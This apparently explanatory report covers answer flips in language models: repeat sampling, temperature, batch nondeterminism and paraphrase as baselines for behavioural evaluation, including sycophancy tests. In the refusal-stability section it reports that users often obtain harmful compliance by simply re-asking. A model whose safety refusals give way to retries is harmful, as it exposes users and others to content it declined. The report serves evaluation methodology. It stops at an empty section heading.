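# How stable are language models' answers? Repetition, temperature and paraphrase as a baseline for behavioural evaluation

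## What an answer flip is and why an evaluation needs a baseline

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes change their final answer when someone asks the same question twice. This change is called an answer flip. If a model first replies "Yes, the agreement is binding", a second reply that concludes "no" is a flip. A second reply of "It is binding, yes, though a court might want proof" is not, because the answer is still yes.

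Flips matter because researchers use them as evidence. Much of what we know about language models comes from behavioural evaluation, which studies a model's inputs and outputs rather than its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on those internal workings, lists deceptive intentions, political orientation, resistance to attacks and a tendency to agree with the user among the things people test for this way. In many such tests, the researcher asks a question, changes something (such as the sex of a patient or the opinion the user has stated), asks again and counts the answers that changed. How well this count measures the effect of the change depends on how many answers would have changed anyway, and evaluators have often not collected that number.

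### One reply is one draw

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far, and then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. Each choice affects the probabilities of later tokens, so a difference of one word early on can change the rest of the reply, including the final answer.

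For every prompt, a language model has a probability distribution over answers. The probability of "yes" is the total probability of all the replies that end in "yes", and the probability of "no" is calculated the same way. The user sees a single draw from this distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, call a response "one realization of a random variable". They recommend estimating the distribution by running the same prompt many times with fixed settings and no earlier context, grouping the replies that mean the same thing, and counting the replies in each group. The grouping also needs checking, because a script that reads "it depends, but probably yes" as a "no" will record flips that the model never made.

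Suppose a model is asked one question 20 times and answers "yes" 16 times and "no" 4 times. The modal share, the fraction of repeated draws that give the most common answer, is 80%. Someone who asked once and got "no" would have a poor idea of how the model usually answers, and two fresh draws will disagree about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). If the answers split 10 to 10, the question is a boundary item, one on which the model's answers split nearly evenly, and two fresh draws will disagree about half the time.

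*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation between a model's answers to one question "prediction noise". Data noise is the separate error that comes from testing a finite sample of the possible questions, and it would remain even if the model always answered each question identically. Prediction noise makes it harder to compare two systems by eye. A practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from the other.

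### Four ways of asking twice

"Asking again" can mean any of several procedures, which differ in what they hold fixed. Suppose a model has answered "yes" to the question "Is a spoken agreement to sell a car binding? Answer yes or no".

| Second asking | What the researcher sends | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The identical prompt, in a fresh conversation | Wording, settings, empty history | Nothing the researcher controls |
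| Paraphrase | "Two people agree out loud on the sale of a car. Does that bind them? Answer yes or no", in a fresh conversation | Meaning, settings, empty history | The words |
| Re-ask | "Please give your final answer again", in the same conversation | The original question, the information available | The first answer is now visible, and someone has asked twice |
| Pushback | "I don't think that's right. Please give your final answer again", in the same conversation | The original question | The first answer is visible, someone has asked twice, and the user disagrees |

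An exact repeat isolates the model's own variability only if the second conversation is fresh. That variability comes from the random choice of tokens and from small numerical differences in the provider's computers, which can alter an answer even at temperature zero. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to use a provider's programming interface, because the chat website may carry memory or custom instructions between conversations. Lin also warns about software that stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt comes in again. The model would then look perfectly stable because the test would be comparing a reply with a stored copy of itself.

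Using a paraphrase requires judging that it means the same as the original, and that judgement can be wrong. A lawyer might object that the paraphrase in the table describes something closer to a sale than the agreement to sell in the original.

When an evaluator repeats a question in the same conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the input for its second. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes the result as a pressure toward conversational coherence. Because the second answer is drawn from a different distribution, two matching answers in one conversation are weaker evidence of stability than two from separate conversations. Repeating the question could also push the model to change its answer, since people often repeat a question when they did not like the answer.

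Pushback is a user message that disputes the model's answer or states a contrary opinion. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, distinguish between asserting the opposite verdict ("I'm fairly sure it isn't binding") and challenging the answer without offering another. Both kinds of pushback contain a re-ask. Comparing the answers before and after pushback therefore measures the combined effect of a new draw, a visible first answer, a repeated request and a disagreement, though evaluators usually want to know the effect of the disagreement alone.

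### Two ideas from psychological testing

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because they have to distinguish a change in a person from variation in the test. They use the term reliability for how consistent scores are across repeated measurements. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe two direct ways to estimate it. For test-retest reliability, the same people take the same form of a test twice, usually some time apart, and the researcher correlates the two sets of scores. For parallel-forms reliability, the same people take two forms written to the same specification within a short interval. Lee and Harris stress that the two coefficients are not interchangeable, because different sources of error affect each. For example, a questionnaire might give the same scores every month but still depend on a detail of its wording, which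 a second form would reveal.

For a language model, an exact repeat corresponds to test-retest and a paraphrase to parallel forms. Lin makes the same comparison. However, the classical coefficients are correlations across a group of test takers, whereas a flip rate is the proportion of answers that changed. A paraphrased prompt also gets a new draw, so any flip rate between original and paraphrase includes the flips that an exact repeat would have produced. The closest classical measure is what Lee and Harris call a coefficient of stability and equivalence, for which both the form and the occasion differ. The exact-repeat rate is also needed to work out how much the wording contributed.

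The analogy fails because people remember the first test. They also get tired, practise and try to be consistent. *We need more replication research*, an article on methods in education, describes the usual compromise of waiting long enough for memory and practice to fade, but not so long that the person has really changed. Sometimes no interval is good enough. *Replicate Me if You Can*, a study of reading, uses different texts in its second session because rereading a text changes eye movements and comprehension.

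Classical test theory handled the difficulty with a thought experiment. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) recounts the story, which the psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick took from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, then "washes his brains" and asks again, many times. Mr. Brown is not sure how he feels, so his answers vary, and the proportion of favourable ones estimates the probability that he gives a favourable answer. The brainwashing makes the trials independent. Nobody can do this to a person, so Borsboom and his co-authors treat it as a device for introducing the statistics.

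With a language model, this is routine because a fresh conversation contains no trace of the previous one. A researcher can therefore sample the distribution that Lord and Novick had to imagine. However, Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that nobody outside the company can verify that runs through a closed commercial interface are statistically independent, and the provider may update the model between runs. When a person's score holds up after six weeks, that is some evidence of a lasting trait. But Lin argues that retesting a model that carries nothing over between conversations measures the spread of its responses to a given input and should not count as evidence of a stable trait.

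A re-ask gives this advantage up. Mr. Brown's brain stays unwashed, and his first answer sheet lies on the table in front of him.

### From "after" to "because"

The rest of this report examines the inference that if an answer changed after X, then X changed it. For example, an evaluator swaps the patient's sex in a medical question, gets different advice, and concludes that the model's advice depends on the patient's sex. Or a user objects, the model reverses its answer, and the evaluator concludes that it gave in to the user.

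Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, criticise this reasoning in counterfactual prompting, the practice of changing one factor in a prompt and attributing any change in the output to that factor. Random sampling is only part of the problem. Changing a patient's sex in a prompt requires changing words, and wording also affects a model's output. Each edit is therefore what causal inference researchers call a compound treatment, because it combines the factor of interest with the particular text used to express it.

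Medicine has the same problem. A man who takes a pill for a cold and feels well within the week would probably have recovered in that time without it. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), control groups have one major purpose, which is to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease. The guidance classifies studies that only compare patients before and after treatment as having no internal control. An evaluation that asks a question, pushes back, asks again and counts the changed answers is a before-and-after study of this type.

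A placebo arm supplies the missing comparison. Its patients get something that looks identical to the treatment but lacks the drug. According to the FDA guidance, this design controls for spontaneous change, the effect of being in a trial, and regression to the mean (the tendency of an unusual first reading to be followed by a more ordinary one), as well as the placebo effect.

Repeated sampling produces an exact counterpart of regression to the mean. In the example with 16 "yes" and 4 "no", one first answer in five will be "no", and a fresh second draw would return to "yes" four times out of five without any input from the user. If the user has meanwhile said "I'd have thought yes", the return looks like deference. In a real conversation, seeing its first answer may make the model more likely to repeat it, so 80% is not the right comparison either. The evaluation needs to measure how often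 the answer changes in the same conversation without the remark.

That measurement is a matched control, a condition identical to the test condition except that the element under study is removed or replaced with something neutral. For pushback, Huang and Zhang replay the same transcript with only the user's disputing line deleted, keeping everything else, including the request to answer again. For an edit inside the question, Yang and colleagues favour a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit does, and liken it to a placebo. An exact repeat would be more like an untreated group, which shows spontaneous change but not the effect of making any edit at all. Yang and colleagues' main requirement is a comparison with some reference distribution, and they do not insist on the paraphrase.

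A clinical trial usually has to compare different patients, and relies on random assignment to make the groups alike. An evaluator has the advantage of being able to ask the same questions under both conditions, from the same starting point, as often as the budget allows.

### Flip rate, stability baseline and excess flip rate

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between two askings. The stability baseline is the flip rate without the influence under study. The excess flip rate is the flip rate with that influence minus the stability baseline, both measured on the same questions.

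Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions and disputes every answer, and the model changes 60 of them, a flip rate of 30%. The evaluator then replays the same 200 conversations without the disputing line, and 44 answers change. The stability baseline is therefore 22%, and the excess flip rate is 8 percentage points. The model did change 30% of its answers after the user disagreed, but that figure is nearly four times too large as an estimate of the disagreement's effect.

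The baseline has to suit the claim. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, uses what it calls a test-retest control, sending a random sample of 500 patient descriptions through the same service twice with identical inputs and settings. This gives a baseline for flips that occur without any edit, but a paraphrase is needed to show how many flips a harmless edit of similar size would cause.

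The subtraction also applies only to totals. It does not identify which of the 60 flips the disagreement caused, and 16 is a net figure, because a challenge might make the model keep some answers it would otherwise have changed.

An excess flip rate can include justified corrections as well as sycophancy, which means moving towards a user's view because the user holds it and not because of evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who changes a belief on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which is not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a shift towards a user's cue as sycophancy only if it also compromises the model's independent judgement or appropriate correction. A deleted-line control removes the flips that would have happened anyway, but it does not distinguish a model that caves in from one that redoes a sum after a challenge and finds its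 mistake. In the toy example, all 8 points could be corrections. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs questions with known answers, which show the direction of each flip, and pushback that contains no new evidence.

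## Sending the identical prompt again: temperature and numerical differences

A model's answer can change when the identical prompt is sent again, either because tokens are chosen at random or because of small numerical differences in the provider's computers. Lowering the temperature reduces the randomness but does not remove the numerical differences.

### From word scores to a sampled answer

For each position in a reply, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, T, divides the scores first:

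pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an account of randomness in AI agents, calls this loop decoding.

Suppose the model has to answer "yes" or "no" with a single token, and "yes" has a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1. At T = 1, the probability of "yes" is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. At T = 0.5, the division doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 0.88. Two independent draws therefore disagree 39% of the time at T = 1 (2 × 0.73 × 0.27) and 21% of the time at T = 0.5 (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results. With a wider gap, temperature has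 much less to work on:

| Temperature | Probability of "yes", scores 2 and 1 | Two draws disagree | Probability of "yes", scores 5 and 1 | Two draws disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 21% | 0.9997 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 45% | 0.94 | 12% |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding.

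The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step. The chance of sampling the top token ten times in a row is then 0.45¹⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. Two long replies sampled at T = 1 will almost never match word for word, though they may well reach the same conclusion.

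The 39% and 21% apply only when the answer is the first thing the model writes. A model that reasons first may sample hundreds of tokens before it answers "yes" or "no", and an evaluator then has to estimate the probability of each answer by repeating the prompt.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw. According to *The Token Not Taken*, it is deterministic as long as the model's weights, the prompt, the settings and the numerical environment stay fixed. On a shared server, the numerical environment varies. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes replies at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic", with a little variation still possible.

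The best-known explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of so large a number. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so adding in a different order changes the scores' last digits.

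A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations in parallel, but the operations a model needs to produce text almost never depend on which calculation finishes first. Many engineers had assumed that the order of addition varies because the GPU adds up results as they finish, which Thinking Machines Lab showed is mostly wrong. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

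The number of requests a server processes together does vary, depending on how busy it is. The server groups several users' requests into a batch and organises the sums in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. In a small batch, it may split one long sum across several processor cores to keep them all busy, whereas in a large batch each core can do a whole sum alone. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get sums done in a different order the second time. *Detent* (2026), which describes a system for serving models, identifies other causes of such differences, including how the server divides a request's tokens between reading the prompt and writing the reply.

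The difference in the last digits usually has no effect, because the most likely token is well ahead. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one ranks first. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It generated 1,000 tokens each time and got 80 distinct completions. The most common appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random would differ more than nine times out of ten. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

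The remedy is to make every operation batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) formally defines this as a request getting the same output regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests there. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical.

The batch-invariant software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of eleven needed a reproducible reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and its throughput fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is mostly limited to debugging and verification.

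Making outputs exactly reproducible now slows responses less than it used to. *BlockLock* (November 2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels still more than double the response time in vLLM, a widely used serving program, but that keeping the shape of the batch fixed adds only 5.4% to 6.9%. Exact reproducibility is therefore now practical for evaluators who run an open-weight model, while those who use a commercial service depend on what the provider has installed.

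### Different text and different answers

The 1,000 Feynman completions first diverged in how they described his birthplace, with some saying Queens and others New York City. Queens is in New York City, so the two answers are consistent. Studies of "nondeterminism" often count differences in text, and that count can be many times larger than the number of times the answer itself changes.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, through OpenAI's API, and to llama3.1-8b, on a local machine. Nicholson then divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. At temperature zero, this ratio was 0.240 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.093 for llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, it was 0.987 for both, so nearly every run produced a new text.

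On these fractions, a model that never varied would score 1/20 or 1/30, not zero. The score for llama3.1-8b corresponds to two or three distinct texts per prompt, and the score for gpt-4o-mini to between five and seven. Nicholson describes the latter as different outputs about a quarter of the time, but the number of distinct texts does not give the chance that two runs differ. Nicholson also ran llama3.1-8b on a single GPU with a batch size of one. If batch size were the only cause, the outputs would not have varied in this setup, but they did, and Nicholson does not identify why. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes small differences between its own runs of open-weight models to GPU operations whose order varies, so batch size may not be the only cause.

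One prompt in the drift study asked for advice on starting a vegetable garden, which has no final answer to flip. Nicholson treats changes in wording as a conservative lower bound on changes in behaviour. For answer flips they are an upper bound, because the wording can change without the answer changing, but not the reverse. Nicholson points to a better pair of measures, proposed by Atil and colleagues in 2025, which score agreement on the exact text separately from agreement on the answer.

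*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of refusals, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

At temperature zero, where the seed has no effect on decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B's text varied across five repetitions for 82.4% of requests, but its label varied for only 9.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the text varied for 26.6% of requests and the label for 5.1%.

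Some of those label changes came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5's five replies were identical character for character, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of those requests. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero are therefore judge errors. The true number could be much higher. If the judge was equally inconsistent across all 876 requests, it would have produced about 51 mixed labels on its own. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical replies.

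The number of possible labels also affects how unstable the answers appear. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of requests got more than one label. For the same replies, that figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, and to 11.4% when he merged it with refusal.

### How consistency falls as temperature rises

Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, used language models to classify the release notes of app updates and, in a second task, the content of product reviews. They ran each classification three times and computed a consistency rate. When the temperature was raised from zero to 1.5, Mistral Large's rate fell from 0.973 to 0.828 on the release notes and from 0.911 to 0.611 on the reviews, where one text could have several labels.

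Temperature had little effect on GPT-4.1. On the release notes, its consistency rate was 0.970 at temperature zero and 0.968 at 1.5, with slightly higher values in between. One possible reason is that its top label usually had a wide lead, as in the right-hand columns of the table above. Both models' consistency rates were below 1 even at temperature zero, although Nowak and colleagues write that this setting removes randomness entirely.

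In the refusal study, instability rose with temperature in every model, though not by the same amount. These are the percentages of requests for which the five seeds did not all get the same label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

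Larsen's flip rate counts any set of five replies that is not unanimous, so it grows with the number of repeats and is not the chance that two replies disagree. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and complies otherwise, two replies disagree 32% of the time, but five replies are not unanimous 67% of the time.

Larsen also measured how often a single run agreed with the majority verdict of the five seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the single run was always one of the five, and a fresh run would agree less often.

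The instability was concentrated in certain requests. Larsen sorted the requests by topic with a keyword search. Across all 20 settings, those involving copyrighted material had an average modal share of 0.57, compared with 0.99 for those about self-harm. Copyright requests were often boundary items, and a benchmark with many of them will look less stable than one with few, even with the same model and temperature.

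Lowering the temperature helps less on such items than the averages suggest. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had language models acting as judges repeat their verdicts at temperatures of 1 and zero. The lower temperature reduced the flip rate of GPT-4o-mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1-mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. With GPT-4.1-mini, 7 of the 29 questions still produced flips at zero, and one had a flip rate of 50%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching on the server.

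### What greedy decoding hides

If a provider served a perfectly batch-invariant model at temperature zero, every exact repeat would match and the baseline rate of changed answers would be 0%. An evaluator would still know very little about how the model behaves at other temperatures.

If a model answers with a single token and refuses a harmful request with a probability of 0.8 at T = 1, greedy decoding refuses every time. An evaluation that uses greedy decoding would record the model as safe, even though one user in five gets the harmful reply at T = 1. Someone who wants that reply can also keep asking. For 69% of the 454 combinations of request and model that had produced at least one full compliance, Larsen calculated that a user should expect to succeed within five tries. The 98.7% agreement at temperature zero shows only that one greedy run is a good guide to other greedy runs, which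 matters to a user only if the product also runs at temperature zero.

Greedy decoding also hides how close a model was to giving the other answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 will both answer "yes" every time. Tests of influence can therefore understate or overstate the effect of a change to the prompt. If a change lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer stays the same and the evaluator records no effect. If another change lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer flips and the evaluator records a complete reversal. The number of flips depends on how many questions had probabilities near 0.5 to begin with, as well as on how strong the influence was.

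When a model reasons before answering, the greedy reply may not contain its most common answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* calls greedy decoding myopic because it chooses each word without regard to what will follow. For example, a reply might open in one of four ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "no", and the other three have a probability of 0.2 each and always lead to "yes". Greedy decoding takes the most probable opening and produces "no", although 60% of sampled replies would be "yes".

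*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic evaluation in general on similar grounds. It says that researchers should study the whole distribution of replies, and that a single greedy reply reduces this distribution to one point and can hide abilities that sampling would reveal. That seems right for questions about how a model behaves in use. But Nowak and colleagues use a model as a measuring instrument, and they recommend a temperature of 0.5 or less for work that has to be reproducible. If a researcher will only ever use low-temperature labels, what matters is how the model behaves at low temperature.

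### Models without a temperature setting

Developers can no longer choose the temperature for many of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the temperature out, and reasoning is always on in both models. Gemini 3 still has the setting, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse performance on difficult problems.

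A service may also accept a temperature setting but ignore it. In *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, Schmalbach reports, citing Google's migration guide, that these two models ignore the value a developer sends. An evaluator could therefore report "temperature 0" in a methods section without knowing that the setting had no effect.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam in repeated waves and found that the temperature setting may not work for every model. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts lists temperature as unsupported, yet a request that included it returned a normal answer. Two replies that the paper compared reached the same correct final value, but their derivations differed token by token. The paper therefore interprets its consistency scores differently for different models. A score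 below 1 reflects variation that remains at temperature zero and, for models where the setting doesn't work, ordinary sampling as well. Either way, the model does not give the same answer every time, which is what the study was meant to detect.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models at temperature 1.0. It could not run GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero, but it repeated part of the test at zero with the other two. On 60 questions where the information given did not settle the answer, neither of those two models declined to answer even once at either temperature. This was a consistent error, not sampling noise. Exact repeats can show that a behaviour is stable, but not that it is correct.

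An evaluator who can't set the temperature can still send the same prompt many times at the provider's default. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, did this with 15 questions about bird flu, sending each one 30 times to both models at a temperature of 1.0. They used another model to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. The average similarity was 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash.

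Those scores look close to perfect partly because Dalla Pria and colleagues rescaled the original measure, which runs from −1 to 1, to run from 0 to 1. Two unrelated texts would therefore score about 0.5. On the original scale, the averages are about 0.86 and 0.94. The replies were also long, averaging nearly 1,600 tokens for GPT-5. Two such replies could score as very similar because they cover the same facts about poultry, cooking temperatures and infection, even if one concludes that the meat is safe to eat and the other that it is not. To find the flip rate, somebody would have to extract the conclusion from each reply and compare the conclusions.

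## Rewording the question: paraphrase, labels and option order

People rarely ask a question in the same words twice. A reworded question is a different string of tokens, so the model computes different scores for its reply, and the answer can change even though the meaning has not. In a multiple-choice question, labelling the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D, or listing them in a different order, can also change which option the model picks.

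### How a harmless change reaches the answer

A rewording can shift the scores equally on two items but flip the answer only on the one near the boundary. Suppose it lowers the score of "yes" by 0.5 relative to "no". If "yes" was ahead by 4, it is still ahead by 3.5, and its probability at a temperature of 1 only falls from 0.98 to 0.97. If "yes" was ahead by 0.2, it is now behind by 0.3, so its probability falls from 0.55 to 0.43 and greedy decoding switches from "yes" to "no".

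Some evidence fits this picture. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's confidence in its output correlated with its stability under rewording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the most important genes from an experiment's results. When the genes were borderline cases, two similar prompts led to different selections, even though each prompt gave nearly the same selection on every run, so exact repeats alone would have made the models look stable. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the selections may have differed partly because the tasks did.

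In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked the words of a multiple-choice question in every possible combination and recorded how strongly the model favoured the correct answer each time. They then calculated how much each group of words contributed beyond the contributions of the smaller groups within it. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template switched the model's answer from dogs, the correct option, to chickens. The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (0.62 to 0.61), but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

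Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the large contributions in their examples reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Across 50 open-weight models, Qin and colleagues found less of this instability in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. The method uses the model's outputs on masked text, so it describes how the answer depends on the words, not the computation inside the network.

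### Paraphrasing whole benchmarks

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They gave the original and its paraphrases to 34 models, keeping the four options in their original order, and took each model's most probable answer. On average, a model gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70–85% of questions.

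A model can be consistent without being accurate. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). Four of the weakest models had identical accuracy on every benchmark, between 0.22 and 0.27, which would happen if they answered every question with the same option number. Such a model never changes its answer, so including it makes the average look more stable.

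It is also unclear how many of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Lunardi and colleagues argue that the meaning was kept because the number of distinct answers rose steadily as they added wordings. But adding a wording can never lower that number, so paraphrases that changed the meaning would also have produced a rise. Some of the 15–30% may come from such paraphrases.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues checked their paraphrases more carefully in *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several for each question, and the researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept a paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged it equivalent and a separate model found that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic check on 92–98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

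Faghih and colleagues then tested 13 models with greedy decoding on about 2,800 questions. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. Each factual answer got one of three grades: correct, incorrect or not attempted. The mismatch rate is the percentage of questions for which the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases. These are the rates for six of the models:

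| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 16.4 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15.0 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 21.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 9.1 | 21.9 | 17.7 | 23.3 |

Qwen 3 0.6B had the highest mismatch rate in the main comparison, 23.3% on MATH-500. Some of the low rates are misleading. Llama 3.1 8B had a mismatch rate of only 2.6% on SimpleQA because it declined to attempt 96% of the questions. Qwen 3 0.6B declined 90% of them and had a mismatch rate of 9.1%. With its reasoning mode on, it declined only 38%, and its mismatch rate rose to 28.4%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, though, reasoning made the Qwen 3 models more consistent.

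The mismatch rate compares one wording with a majority, so it is not the flip rate between two wordings. Faghih and colleagues also report a closer measure, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different grades. For GPT-4.1, this was 14% on SimpleQA, 10% on TruthfulQA, 8% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH-500. This measure still misses flips between two different wrong answers, because both get the same grade.

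Faulty paraphrases probably explain part of the instability in the stronger models. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, while GPT-3.5's stayed just under 13%. They conclude that the stricter check makes no difference to their findings. This holds for the weaker models, but the check removed between a third and a half of the mismatches for the two GPT-4.1 models.

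Faghih and colleagues never ran the same prompt twice. They attribute the changes to the wording because they used greedy decoding, but greedy replies can also vary between runs, so it is unknown how many of GPT-4.1's mismatches would have occurred if they had repeated the original wording.

### Steady scores, changing answers

Most of these flips do not show up in a model's accuracy. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, accuracy typically changed by less than 5 percentage points. Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when graded by the majority of its answers to the paraphrases, yet its grades changed on 89 of the 385 questions (23.1%). The model lost 22 correct answers and gained 22 others, and the remaining 45 questions moved between a wrong answer and no attempt.

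When questions are reworded, the change in accuracy is the number of answers that become correct minus the number that become incorrect, divided by the number of questions. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when many answers change. Lunardi and colleagues found that most models did slightly worse on paraphrased questions, but the order of the models barely changed (a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark). This suggests that a ranking of models is more reliable than a model's answer to a single question.

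The clearest example comes from *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, November 2026), which did include exact repeats. On 50 reasoning questions with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o got 39 right with the original option labels and 39 right with different ones. But 11 answers differed between the two runs: five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Four answers changed when the original prompt was repeated exactly, so the excess flip rate from relabelling was 7 in 50, or 14 percentage points. Satla and Nagaraj picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it is not a typical result.

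### Labels and option order

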